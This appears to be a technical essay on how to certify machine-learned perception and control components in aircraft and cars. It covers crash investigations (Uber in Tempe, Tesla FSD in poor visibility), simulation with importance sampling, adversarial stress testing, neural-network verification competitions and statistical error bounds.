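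The published figures for BiT suggest that installing two copies with different seeds, and raising an alarm when they disagree, would miss many errors. On ObjectNet, two copies gave the same answer for 74.7 percent of the images on average, although each was right on only 52.0 percent. They must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least 22.7 percent, where comparing them would raise no alarm. On ordinary images they gave the same wrong answer on at least 7.4 percent, whereas both would be wrong on only about 1.9 percent if their mistakes were independent. Mislabelled pictures in the benchmark account for some of that overlap, but it is hard to see how a maker could enter the two copies in a fault tree as independent channels.

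### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The road was dry and had street lighting, and Uber had set no limits on testing at night, so the car was operating within its stated conditions. None of its sensors reported a fault. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

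| Seconds before impact | What the system took Herzberg for | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
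| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. That alone need not have been fatal, since a car should also avoid hitting bicycles and unknown objects. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, and with them the evidence that it was moving steadily across the road. The system's design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

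When the system finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary hard braking. After that second, the system calculated that even its maximum permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so it sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown. The car was doing 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

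The car had been travelling at about 20 metres a second, and stopping from that speed takes about 42 metres under the system's own braking limits. It therefore had to start braking a little over two seconds before the impact. Its radar had first detected Herzberg more than three seconds before that braking point, when she was roughly 110 metres away. The National Academies committee uses a very similar example to discuss hedging against uncertainty in general. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down, which gives its cameras a better chance of recognising the object as it gets nearer.

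The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road because of a phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That is believable, but Uber's engineers knew this scenario in detail by then, so it is little evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual combination of ordinary things.

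### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

The American investigation of Tesla concerns ordinary objects that the car's cameras view poorly, whereas Uber's car misidentified an unusual pedestrian in good conditions. The system under investigation, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes the car under the driver's supervision. It now relies only on cameras. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

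The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. In one of them, in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, a Model Y killed a pedestrian (Fortune, 2024). NHTSA had counted nine crashes by the time the evaluation ended in March 2026. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras, such as glare or dust in the air, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD either lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

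The day after Tesla reported the Rimrock death to the agency in June 2024, it began work on an update to the warning software. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more recent incidents that may be related, but it has not concluded that the cars have a defect.

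The case was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". A certifier would have wanted the detection distances before the first car was sold, but American car makers do not need the regulator's approval before they sell a new model.

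The nine crashes alone are not enough to calculate a failure rate. The agency believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it has asked for the miles driven with FSD each month. A complete count of miles would give only an overall crash rate. Estimating the rate in poor visibility would also require knowing how many of those miles the cars drove in glare, fog or dust.

The crashes also expose a weakness in the formula for harm per use, which separates the chance that the monitor misses a departure from the chance that the component then fails. In a car that has only cameras, glare that hides the vehicle ahead may also spoil the images the monitor needs to recognise glare. The component may therefore be most likely to fail in the departures that the monitor misses. In that case, measuring the two chances in separate tests and averaging the component's failure rate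 over all poor visibility would give too optimistic a result.

### Accuracy in every scenario

The National Academies committee concludes in Finding 3-8 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that "discount rare events" and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. The committee wants engineers to redesign components so that they keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational design domain.

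In practice, the maker replaces the single average with a catalogue of scenarios, sets an accuracy target for each one, stricter where a mistake would do more harm, and collects enough data on each to meet it. Training then weights mistakes by their consequences. In the fog example, if a mistake in fog counted ten times as much as one in clear air, the adjustment that made the aid worse in fog would raise the weighted error by about 0.7 points, so the algorithm would reject it. A separate team collects its own data and checks whether the component meets the target in every scenario.

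Testing is feasible for modest targets. The earlier example of ten factors with four levels each has 720 two-factor combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 failure-free trials of each combination under the zero-failure rule. Each approach covers 45 combinations, so about 48,000 well-chosen approaches would be enough. The same plan would require 480 million approaches for a limit of 1 in ten million.

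The redesign would address the first cause of failure, the neglect of rare conditions, as long as someone has listed those conditions. It would help less with shortcuts and missing features, since a network can meet its target in every scenario by relying on a cue that happens to hold in all the data collected for those scenarios. The committee acknowledges that makers would still have to assume how often each condition occurs in service when they calibrate a component's confidence.

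## Can simulation supply the rare conditions?

A maker could wait years for fog, low sun and a half-repainted runway to occur together, but a flight simulator can render the combination on demand. Simulated approaches endanger nobody, and hundreds of computers can run them in parallel. Simulation is therefore the obvious way to fill the catalogue of scenarios that the National Academies committee recommends. A certifier can learn a lot from it about how a component behaves in rare conditions, but far less about how often those conditions occur, because somebody has to enter their frequency into the simulator.

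### Why random simulation is slow

The most direct method is to draw the conditions of each run at random, in their natural proportions, and count the failures. If the component fails with probability p, then N runs should produce about Np failures. Such a count typically varies by about its own square root, so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Np). O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, express this as a required number of runs:

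N ≈ 1 / (p × e²)

where e is the relative error that the tester will accept. For an error of 10 percent, the tester needs about 100/p runs, enough to produce roughly a hundred failures.

If the landing aid fails once in a million approaches, estimating that rate takes 100 million runs. In He and Schumann's simulations, each run down a runway took about three minutes. At that speed, one computer would need about 570 years, and a thousand computers about seven months. Estimating a failure rate of one in ten million would take ten times as long. The zero-failure rule requires only 3/p runs, but it gives an upper limit on the rate instead of an estimate.

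### Importance sampling

Most of those runs are spent on easy conditions. Importance sampling saves them by making difficult conditions common in the simulator and then correcting for the distortion. Suppose that blinding glare occurs on 1 real approach in 1,000, and that the landing aid fails dangerously on 2 percent of approaches in glare and never otherwise. Its true failure rate is therefore 20 per million approaches, though the tester does not know this and proceeds as follows:

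1. Choose how often each condition should appear in the simulator. Here, half of 10,000 simulated approaches have glare.
2. Run the simulator and record the failures. The 5,000 approaches in glare produce about 100.
3. Give each run a weight, which is the real probability of its conditions divided by the probability of drawing them in the simulator. For glare, this is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002.
4. Add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs. The result is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 20 per million.

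Random simulation would have needed 5 million runs for the same precision, 500 times as many. But the weight includes the real frequency of glare, which the tester must get from another source. The table gives the result for three assumed frequencies.

| Assumed frequency of glare | Weight of each run in glare | Estimated failures per million approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 2 |
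| 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 200 |

All three estimates come from the same 10,000 runs and the same 100 failures. A tenfold error in the assumed frequency of the conditions causes a tenfold error in the estimate, and another million runs would not reveal it. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that a simulated accident rate is meaningful only if someone can estimate the distribution of real conditions, which nobody can do for novel ones.

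If the simulated glare resembles real glare, the certifier learns that the aid fails on about 2 percent of approaches in glare. It would help if makers reported such figures separately from the assumed frequencies, so that anyone can redo the calculation when better exposure data arrive.

The saving is also limited to conditions where the tester expected trouble. An approach without glare has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of one with glare. A single failure without glare would therefore add 200 per million to the estimate, ten times as much as all the failures in glare combined. Seeing no such failures in 5,000 runs is weak evidence, because under the zero-failure rule the rate could still be as high as 6 in 10,000. A condition that the simulator cannot produce adds nothing to the estimate, however common it is in reality.

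*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring only the size of the set of dangerous scenarios, ignoring how often each one occurs. The manufacturer then needs to collect much less data, but the result is no longer a crash rate. A car that fails in a few common situations could score better than one that fails in many very rare situations.

### Searching for failures

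A tester who only wants to find faults does not need to know how often each condition occurs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between finding any input that makes a system fail, finding the most likely such input, and estimating the probability of failure. In a directed search, an algorithm uses the result of each simulated run to choose a next run that is more likely to end in failure. Such a search finds failures, and sometimes the most likely ones, without estimating their probability.

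One such search, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied the search to a small network that steers a simulated Cessna along a taxiway. Once a second, the network received a picture from a camera on the right wing, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. In 400 random simulations under four kinds of cloud, the aircraft was on average less than 30 centimetres from the centreline after 20 seconds, and never much more than a metre from it.

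They then let the algorithm alter the pictures. At each step, the algorithm chose a side and a strength, and a verification tool calculated which small change to the pixels, at that strength, would push the steering furthest to that side. The algorithm scored better for smaller changes, which the researchers assumed to be more likely, and received a large penalty if the aircraft stayed within 10 metres of the centreline.

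The algorithm found no failure when each pixel could change by at most 2.7 percent of the full brightness range. At 2.8 percent, its changes drove the aircraft off the taxiway after 26 pictures. At 3.5 percent, pushing the aircraft to the left every time did not cause a failure, but the algorithm found that turning it right and then sharply left did. Random changes of the same size never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centreline.

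Julian and colleagues also found that the aircraft had crossed the centreline in the gap between two painted dashes, where the network was easier to mislead. When they replayed the disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in a gap, which gave them a cause that an engineer could act on.

They did not obtain a failure rate. They based their likelihoods on an assumed bell curve, not on measurements of skid marks or puddles. Real disturbances would have to come close to the worst possible pattern many times in a row. The 400 random runs do not establish a low rate either, because under the zero-failure rule the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 130.

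In a similar study, Boeing gave researchers at Berkeley a taxiing network without describing its training images, so they would not know in advance where its gaps might be. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the Berkeley team searched for failures by varying six scene parameters, including the aircraft's starting position and orientation. A certifier could also ask for tests by a team that has not been told what the training data contains.

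Moss and colleagues use simulation both to find failures and to estimate how likely they are. They fit a statistical model to the completed runs and use it to predict where the system will fail. They then choose further runs where the model is uncertain, near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and in the predicted failure regions. Finally, they estimate the probability of failure by importance sampling on the statistical model, which takes much less computation to run than the simulator. They tried this on a network that detects runways, and reported in 2023 that the method was supplementing the FAA's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The runway test varied only the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, so its estimate doesn't account for variation in the weather or the condition of the runway paint.

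### Accelerated driving tests

The largest reductions in testing effort have come from simulated driving. O'Kelly and colleagues modelled a 2-kilometre stretch of Californian highway with five other vehicles, whose behaviour they learned from recorded traffic. After each batch of runs, their algorithm shifted the sampling distribution towards the most dangerous runs. The resulting distribution favoured scenarios in which other vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it drove 20 percent faster. Dangerous events became 2 to 20 times as common as in random simulation, although learning the distribution took 100 batches of 5,000 runs in one experiment.

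Feng, Sun and colleagues reported in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) that their method reduced the testing needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They trained the surrounding cars to drive normally most of the time and to make a hostile manoeuvre only at selected moments. More than 99 percent of moments in traffic involve no danger, so they left those moments out of the training. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in about 3 tests per 1,000, compared with 1.6 per 10 million in natural traffic. After they weighted the crashes to correct for the added hostile manoeuvres, the two rates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the crash rate with a margin of 30 percent took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million.

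Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Using the car's real steering and braking removed one source of error. But the experiments covered only road layouts and the movements of other vehicles. They suggest that others could add weather by collecting large amounts of natural data, but that would bring back the problem of exposure.

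### Simulators built on generative models

More recent simulators use generative models, which learn from recordings to produce new traffic with similar statistics. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that these models can produce realistic driving without realistic crashes, because the recordings contain so few crashes. They therefore gave each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking a nearby vehicle, and adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the crash statistics resembled real ones. In a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test site, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

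The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the simulator had been tuned to crash statistics. It is evidence that the tuning worked for human drivers, but it doesn't show whether the simulated drivers would react realistically to an automated car that brakes at odd moments.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), tests Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimates that it has about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic skills. It hit no pedestrians at a crosswalk but hit 79 percent of those who crossed elsewhere, in a set of deliberately risky cases. The simulation also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and the developers then fixed it.

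This system is so far from the target that the simulator's uncertainties hardly matter, but they would matter a great deal for a system that seemed slightly safer than a human driver. The tests also assumed daylight, dry weather and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. The method examines the decisions of a car whose equipment works properly, so it does not cover problems such as glare that hides a vehicle from the camera.

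*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, a simulator that retrieves records of real crashes resembling the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated traffic. It is meant to correct biases in how existing simulators represent driver behaviour, vehicle motion and the distribution of dangerous events. Real crashes are a better guide than invented ones, but the records cannot include a kind of crash that has never happened.

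### The gap between simulator and reality

Salako and Muhammad note that accelerated tests typically depend on complete prior distributions, detailed data or validated simulation models. The simplest way to validate a simulator is to check whether a component trained on its images also works on real ones. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel developed a network that finds airport signs using 500 images from a flight simulator, then tested it on about 50 frames from real cockpit videos. The design is sound, but the real sample is small. If each frame counts as one trial, establishing their required 95 percent precision with 95 percent confidence would take at least 59 frames with no errors.

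Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose accepting a simulator if its estimate of a failure rate is within a set tolerance of the estimate from real driving, with a stated confidence. In their example, 500 real scenarios include 17 near-misses (3.4 percent), and 2,000 simulated ones include 45 (2.25 percent). The difference is 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.88. If the tolerance is 2 points and the required confidence is 95 percent, the simulator fails, because the confidence that the difference is within tolerance is only 83 percent. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises this to 91 percent, which is still too low, so the developers have to improve the simulator itself. The improved simulator produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs, which is just enough to pass.

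A tolerance of 2 percentage points is 200,000 times a limit of one in ten million, so the criterion is useful for near-misses, which are common, but not for the rare failures that certifiers care about. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a small real sample will usually contain no such failures, so a simulator that wrongly produced none would pass. Similar failure rates in simulation and reality can also come from different kinds of failure. Zhao and colleagues think trust in a simulator must rest partly on the quality of its physical models and of its development.

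Regulators rely on a similar mix of evidence. For example, the European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles accept simulated tests if the maker shows that the simulator is credible, partly by comparing its results with those of physical tests. But the rules set no general numerical limit on how far the two may differ.

### When to stop testing

Zhao and colleagues also criticize scenario-based testing more broadly. In this approach, testers choose conditions because they are difficult, not because they are common. They argue that it has no sound rule for when to stop and gives no estimate of the remaining risk. There are too many possible combinations of conditions to test them all, and any division of speed or distance into bands is somewhat arbitrary. Even testers who cover every band can't tell from this how often the car will crash.

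Testing every type of scenario equally is not always the best way to find the faults that matter. In an invented example, a tester can run 10,000 tests and divides driving into 100 types of scenario, one of which contains a fault that causes a failure in 1 percent of its cases. Running 100 tests of each type gives a 63 percent chance of finding the fault. If the tests are instead drawn at random from real driving, the chance is only about 10 percent when that type makes up 0.1 percent of driving, but practically 100 percent when it makes up 10 percent. The fault also causes a hundred times as many failures when the type is that common, so missing it would be much worse.

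*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that researchers widely consider scenario testing more efficient than long road trials, and that standards and regulations already include it. Scenario testing can also provide an estimate of risk if the tester determines how many times per hour each scenario occurs. The tester multiplies the failure rate in each scenario by its frequency, then adds the results to get the overall rate. Zhao and colleagues agree that this is possible in principle. But it requires the same exposure data as importance sampling, and a list of scenarios that leaves out nothing important.

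Another defence, from Liu and colleagues, is that routine situations deserve more attention than rare ones. They cite a study in which over 90 percent of automated vehicles' crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test routine driving thoroughly, but unusual conditions could still be more dangerous per mile, because they may account for far less than 10 percent of the miles driven.

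They also propose a stopping rule. If a car passes one test case, they assume it will also pass similar cases within a range that shrinks as the cases get riskier. Testing stops when these ranges cover enough of the possibilities to reach a chosen level of confidence. For a vehicle cutting in ahead, 36 cases were enough for 95 percent. But the calculation sets the probability of a hidden failure within a passed range to zero, so the 95 percent depends on that assumption. Julian and colleagues' taxiing network gives reason to doubt it, because the same disturbances could push the aircraft off the edge from one starting point but not from another on the same taxiway.

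## Can mathematical guarantees replace testing?

Testers usually assume that a component that passes one test would also pass very similar ones. For some learned components, engineers can prove this. One proof can cover infinitely many inputs, so it avoids the enormous number of trials that the zero-failure rule requires. But someone has to specify which inputs the proof covers, and nobody knows how to specify "every approach in fog" in terms of the landing aid's camera images.

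Engineers use "guarantee" for results that make different assumptions about the input. Formal verification covers every input in a mathematically defined region. Exhaustive checking covers every entry in a finite list. A statistical guarantee limits the error rate on inputs from the same distribution as the test data, but doesn't cover any particular input.

### Proving a property for a whole region

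Formal verification starts from a property of the form

for every input in region R, the output is in set S

For a collision-avoidance network, R might be every situation in which the other aircraft is far away and flying slowly, and S might be every piece of advice except a sharp turn. A program called a solver then tries to prove that every input in R produces an output in S, or to find a counterexample. It may run out of time before it does either.

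Most of the networks in question only add, multiply by fixed numbers and apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof would be easy without the ReLUs, because the output would then be a linear function of the input. Each ReLU adds a bend. In a toy network, the input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. To prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, a solver would do the following:

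1. Bound each neuron separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This is too loose, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which no value of x can cause.
2. Split one neuron into its two cases. If x is positive, the second neuron is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron is 0 and the output is again at most 1.
3. Combine the cases. The output is below 1.5 in both, so the property holds for every x.

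A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits. Good bounds usually rule out most of them without a split. The general problem is NP-complete. Running the network on a proposed counterexample checks it quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark that shows why. It consists of logic puzzles in which the solver must find yes-or-no values that make every clause in a list true, such as "A or B or not C". Each puzzle becomes a network with one input per variable, and the property fails exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A tool that verified every network quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

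### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known early success was with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft, and five outputs scoring the possible turns. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked ten safety properties on these networks, which were ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that their solver lets the input and output of a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a neuron into cases only when necessary. Some of the original runs took days, and some never finished.

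Progress since then has been fast. Ladner and colleagues organise VNN-COMP, an annual contest between verification tools, which still includes the ACAS Xu networks. In 2026, three tools settled whether all 186 properties tested on these networks hold, within a limit of 116 seconds per property. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter of the properties researchers had hoped for are false.

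The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. The table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
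| Aircraft taxiing, with an image generator | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the tool settled every question about it. The comparison is slightly unfair because the transformer benchmark excludes easy questions. Even so, its questions allow each colour value to change by only 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, and the transformers label only about 60 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

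Makers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One network in the competition labels 83.5 percent of small test pictures correctly. For 66.0 percent of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per colour value alters the answer. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent. A certifier can hardly accept either network in an airplane.

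The solvers also make mistakes. The winner gave one wrong answer, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. One entrant reported proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the winner proved only 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the benchmark leaves out nearly all pictures with known counterexamples, so the contest had little chance of catching a false proof there. Ladner and colleagues want solvers eventually to produce proofs that another program can check. They also point out that many solvers calculate with exact numbers, while the real network runs on a chip that rounds, so a result with a very small margin may not hold on the aircraft.

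### Why fog is hard to write as a region

Nearly all these image properties concern small changes to one known picture. Fog changes a picture a lot, and changes all the pixels together. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, with asphalt at 0.2, painted markings at 0.9 and fog at 0.8. As the fog thickens, the asphalt might brighten to 0.74 while the paint dims to 0.81. The simplest region that contains all these pictures lets each pixel vary separately within its own range. But that region also contains a picture in which most of the asphalt stays at 0.2 and one stripe brightens to 0.74, like a marking in the wrong place. The solver would probably return that picture as a counterexample, although no fog could produce it.

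An engineer could instead model fog with a formula that varies only its thickness, which a solver might well be able to handle. But real fog also drifts in banks, glows around lights and leaves the runway wet, so the proof would cover only simplified fog. Unfamiliar objects are even harder to describe. For a cow on the runway, an engineer would have to anticipate the possibility and then define a region that captures what any cow looks like in pixels.

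The National Academies committee acknowledges that simple image changes often cannot describe shifts such as a change in the weather, and that verification is orders of magnitude behind current perception models. It suggests learning the changes with a generative model, which turns a few numbers into a realistic picture, and then verifying the generator and the component together. The taxiing benchmark in the table does this, using as inputs the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. The proofs cover every picture the generator can make from these inputs, but they do not cover a half-repainted taxiway if the generator cannot draw one.

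Another benchmark shows how narrow a realistic region can be. It tests whether a robot's vision system still recognises an object after camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Tools settled 99 of its 100 questions.

### Checking every input

A computer can test some learned components on every possible input, as Ashmore's team did with a control algorithm. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues did the same for simplified versions of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). The advice in ACAS X comes from a table that engineers calculated in advance. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but one of the latest flight management computers has only half a gigabyte. A neural network can store most of the table in far less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

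A Safety Net corrects those entries:

1. Train small networks on the whole table. Overfitting does no harm, because there are no other inputs to generalise to.
2. Run the networks on every entry and compare their advice with the table's.
3. Store each entry that they get wrong, with the right answer, in a small correction table.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest entry and look for it in the correction table. If it is not there, use the network's advice.

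| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.4 MB | 1.5 MB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.6 MB | 232 MB |

The combined system gives the original table's advice at every entry, no matter how good the networks are. A worse network only makes the correction table bigger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 megabytes.

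The guarantee covers only the table entries, not the situations between them. The horizontal table lists the other aircraft's bearing in steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can misplace an aircraft that is 40,000 feet away by about 3,100 feet to one side. Unlike the original system, the Safety Net does not interpolate between neighbouring entries. An earlier version from 2021 avoided this gap by dividing the space into 304,000 boxes and using formal verification to check the network's advice throughout each box. But that version covered only one pair of speeds and one moment in the encounter.

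The new version is also much simpler than the real system. In the horizontal case, it fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the standard covers 0 to 600 knots. At a comparable spacing, the full horizontal table would have about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the system, instead of 53,792. The finished horizontal system takes about 20 microseconds per input on a workstation's processor, so checking 1.2 billion entries would still be practical, taking one computer under seven hours.

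The number of inputs limits exhaustive checking. If each input has 40 levels, one computer at that speed could check every combination of six inputs in a day, eight inputs in about four years, and ten inputs in 6,700 years. This method therefore suits functions of a handful of measured quantities, such as collision avoidance or engine control. A landing aid takes thousands of pixels as inputs, which is far too many to check exhaustively.

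### Bounding the error rate from test data

For components like the landing aid, the remaining option is statistical. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a network's true error as the total probability, under the operational profile, of all the inputs that it gets wrong. Nobody can calculate this directly, but a test on n fresh inputs gives an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from the 1960s, limits how misleading the estimate can be:

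P(true error exceeds measured error by m or more) ≤ e^(−2nm²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to d, the accepted chance of being misled, and solving for m gives, with confidence 1 − d,

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/d) / (2n))

With a million test images and d = 0.05, the margin is √(3.0 / 2,000,000), or about 0.0012. The result holds for a network of any size, and the tester does not need to look inside it. As with the zero-failure rule, the test images must be drawn independently from the operational profile, and the maker must not have used them to train or choose between networks.

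A margin of 0.0012 is 12,000 times a limit of one in ten million. Hoeffding's formula is loose for good components because it also has to hold for error rates near 50 percent, where test results vary most by chance. If the network gets all million images right, the zero-failure rule puts the error rate below 3 in a million, which is about 400 times smaller than Hoeffding's margin. To bring that margin down to one in ten million, a maker would need 150 trillion images, compared with 30 million under the zero-failure rule.

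Learning theorists also derive bounds from the training data, without a separate test. These bounds have to be much looser because training picks the network that does best on the training data. Its good score may be partly luck, so the bound must hold for every network that training could have picked. If there are K of them, ln(1/d) in the formula becomes ln(K/d). A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln K is about 22 million. With a million training images, the margin is 3.3, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Theorists can tighten the bounds by counting the possibilities less crudely, but Christensen and colleagues note that EASA, which asks makers for generalisation bounds, accepts that these are typically too loose for large networks.

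### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction limits how far off each answer is likely to be, rather than how often the component is wrong. The component gives a range or set of answers, and the method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the range or set includes the correct answer. The National Academies committee illustrates this with pictures of a fox squirrel, where the set may contain a single label for an easy picture and contains several for a harder one.

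Suppose the landing aid estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and its maker wants a range that contains the true distance 99 percent of the time. The maker records the aid's error on each of 999 approaches not used in training and sorts the errors by size. If the 990th smallest is 4 metres, the aid reports its estimate plus or minus 4 metres from then on. The next approach brings the number of errors to 1,000. If nothing distinguishes that approach from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it is among the smallest 990, and so within 4 metres, is therefore at least 99 percent.

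That condition is called exchangeability, and it means that any order of the 1,000 approaches is equally likely. It holds when the approaches are drawn independently from one unchanging source, but not when the new approach is to a half-repainted runway, unless such runways were as common among the 999 earlier approaches as they are now.

The 99 percent is also an average over all approaches. If fog occurs on 1.6 percent of them and the range is always right in clear air, it can be wrong on more than 60 percent of the foggy approaches and still be right on 99 percent overall. To produce a range that is wrong only once in ten million approaches, the method still needs about ten million recorded approaches.

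### A statistical certificate for regulators

In April 2026, Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University proposed in *Bounding the Black Box* that regulators use statistical guarantees to certify AI systems in general. They object that the European Union's AI Act and similar frameworks require makers to control risk but never state how much risk is acceptable. In their scheme, a public authority first sets a maximum failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate. The maker then shows by sampling that the system meets the limit. An outsider can repeat the test without seeing the network's internals, which is an advantage over process documents.

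The sampling method, RoMA, applies thousands of random disturbances to one input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It fits a bell curve to these values, after transforming them if necessary, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set level. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

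Their example is an automatic braking system limited to one failure in a billion hours, but they describe the procedure without measuring a real system. They say a maker can calculate in advance how many samples the limit requires, but they don't give the number. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs for a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence. A million computers, each testing a thousand images a second, would need 73 years. The example also compares a failure probability per image with a limit per hour, although an hour of video at thirty images a second contains 108,000 images.

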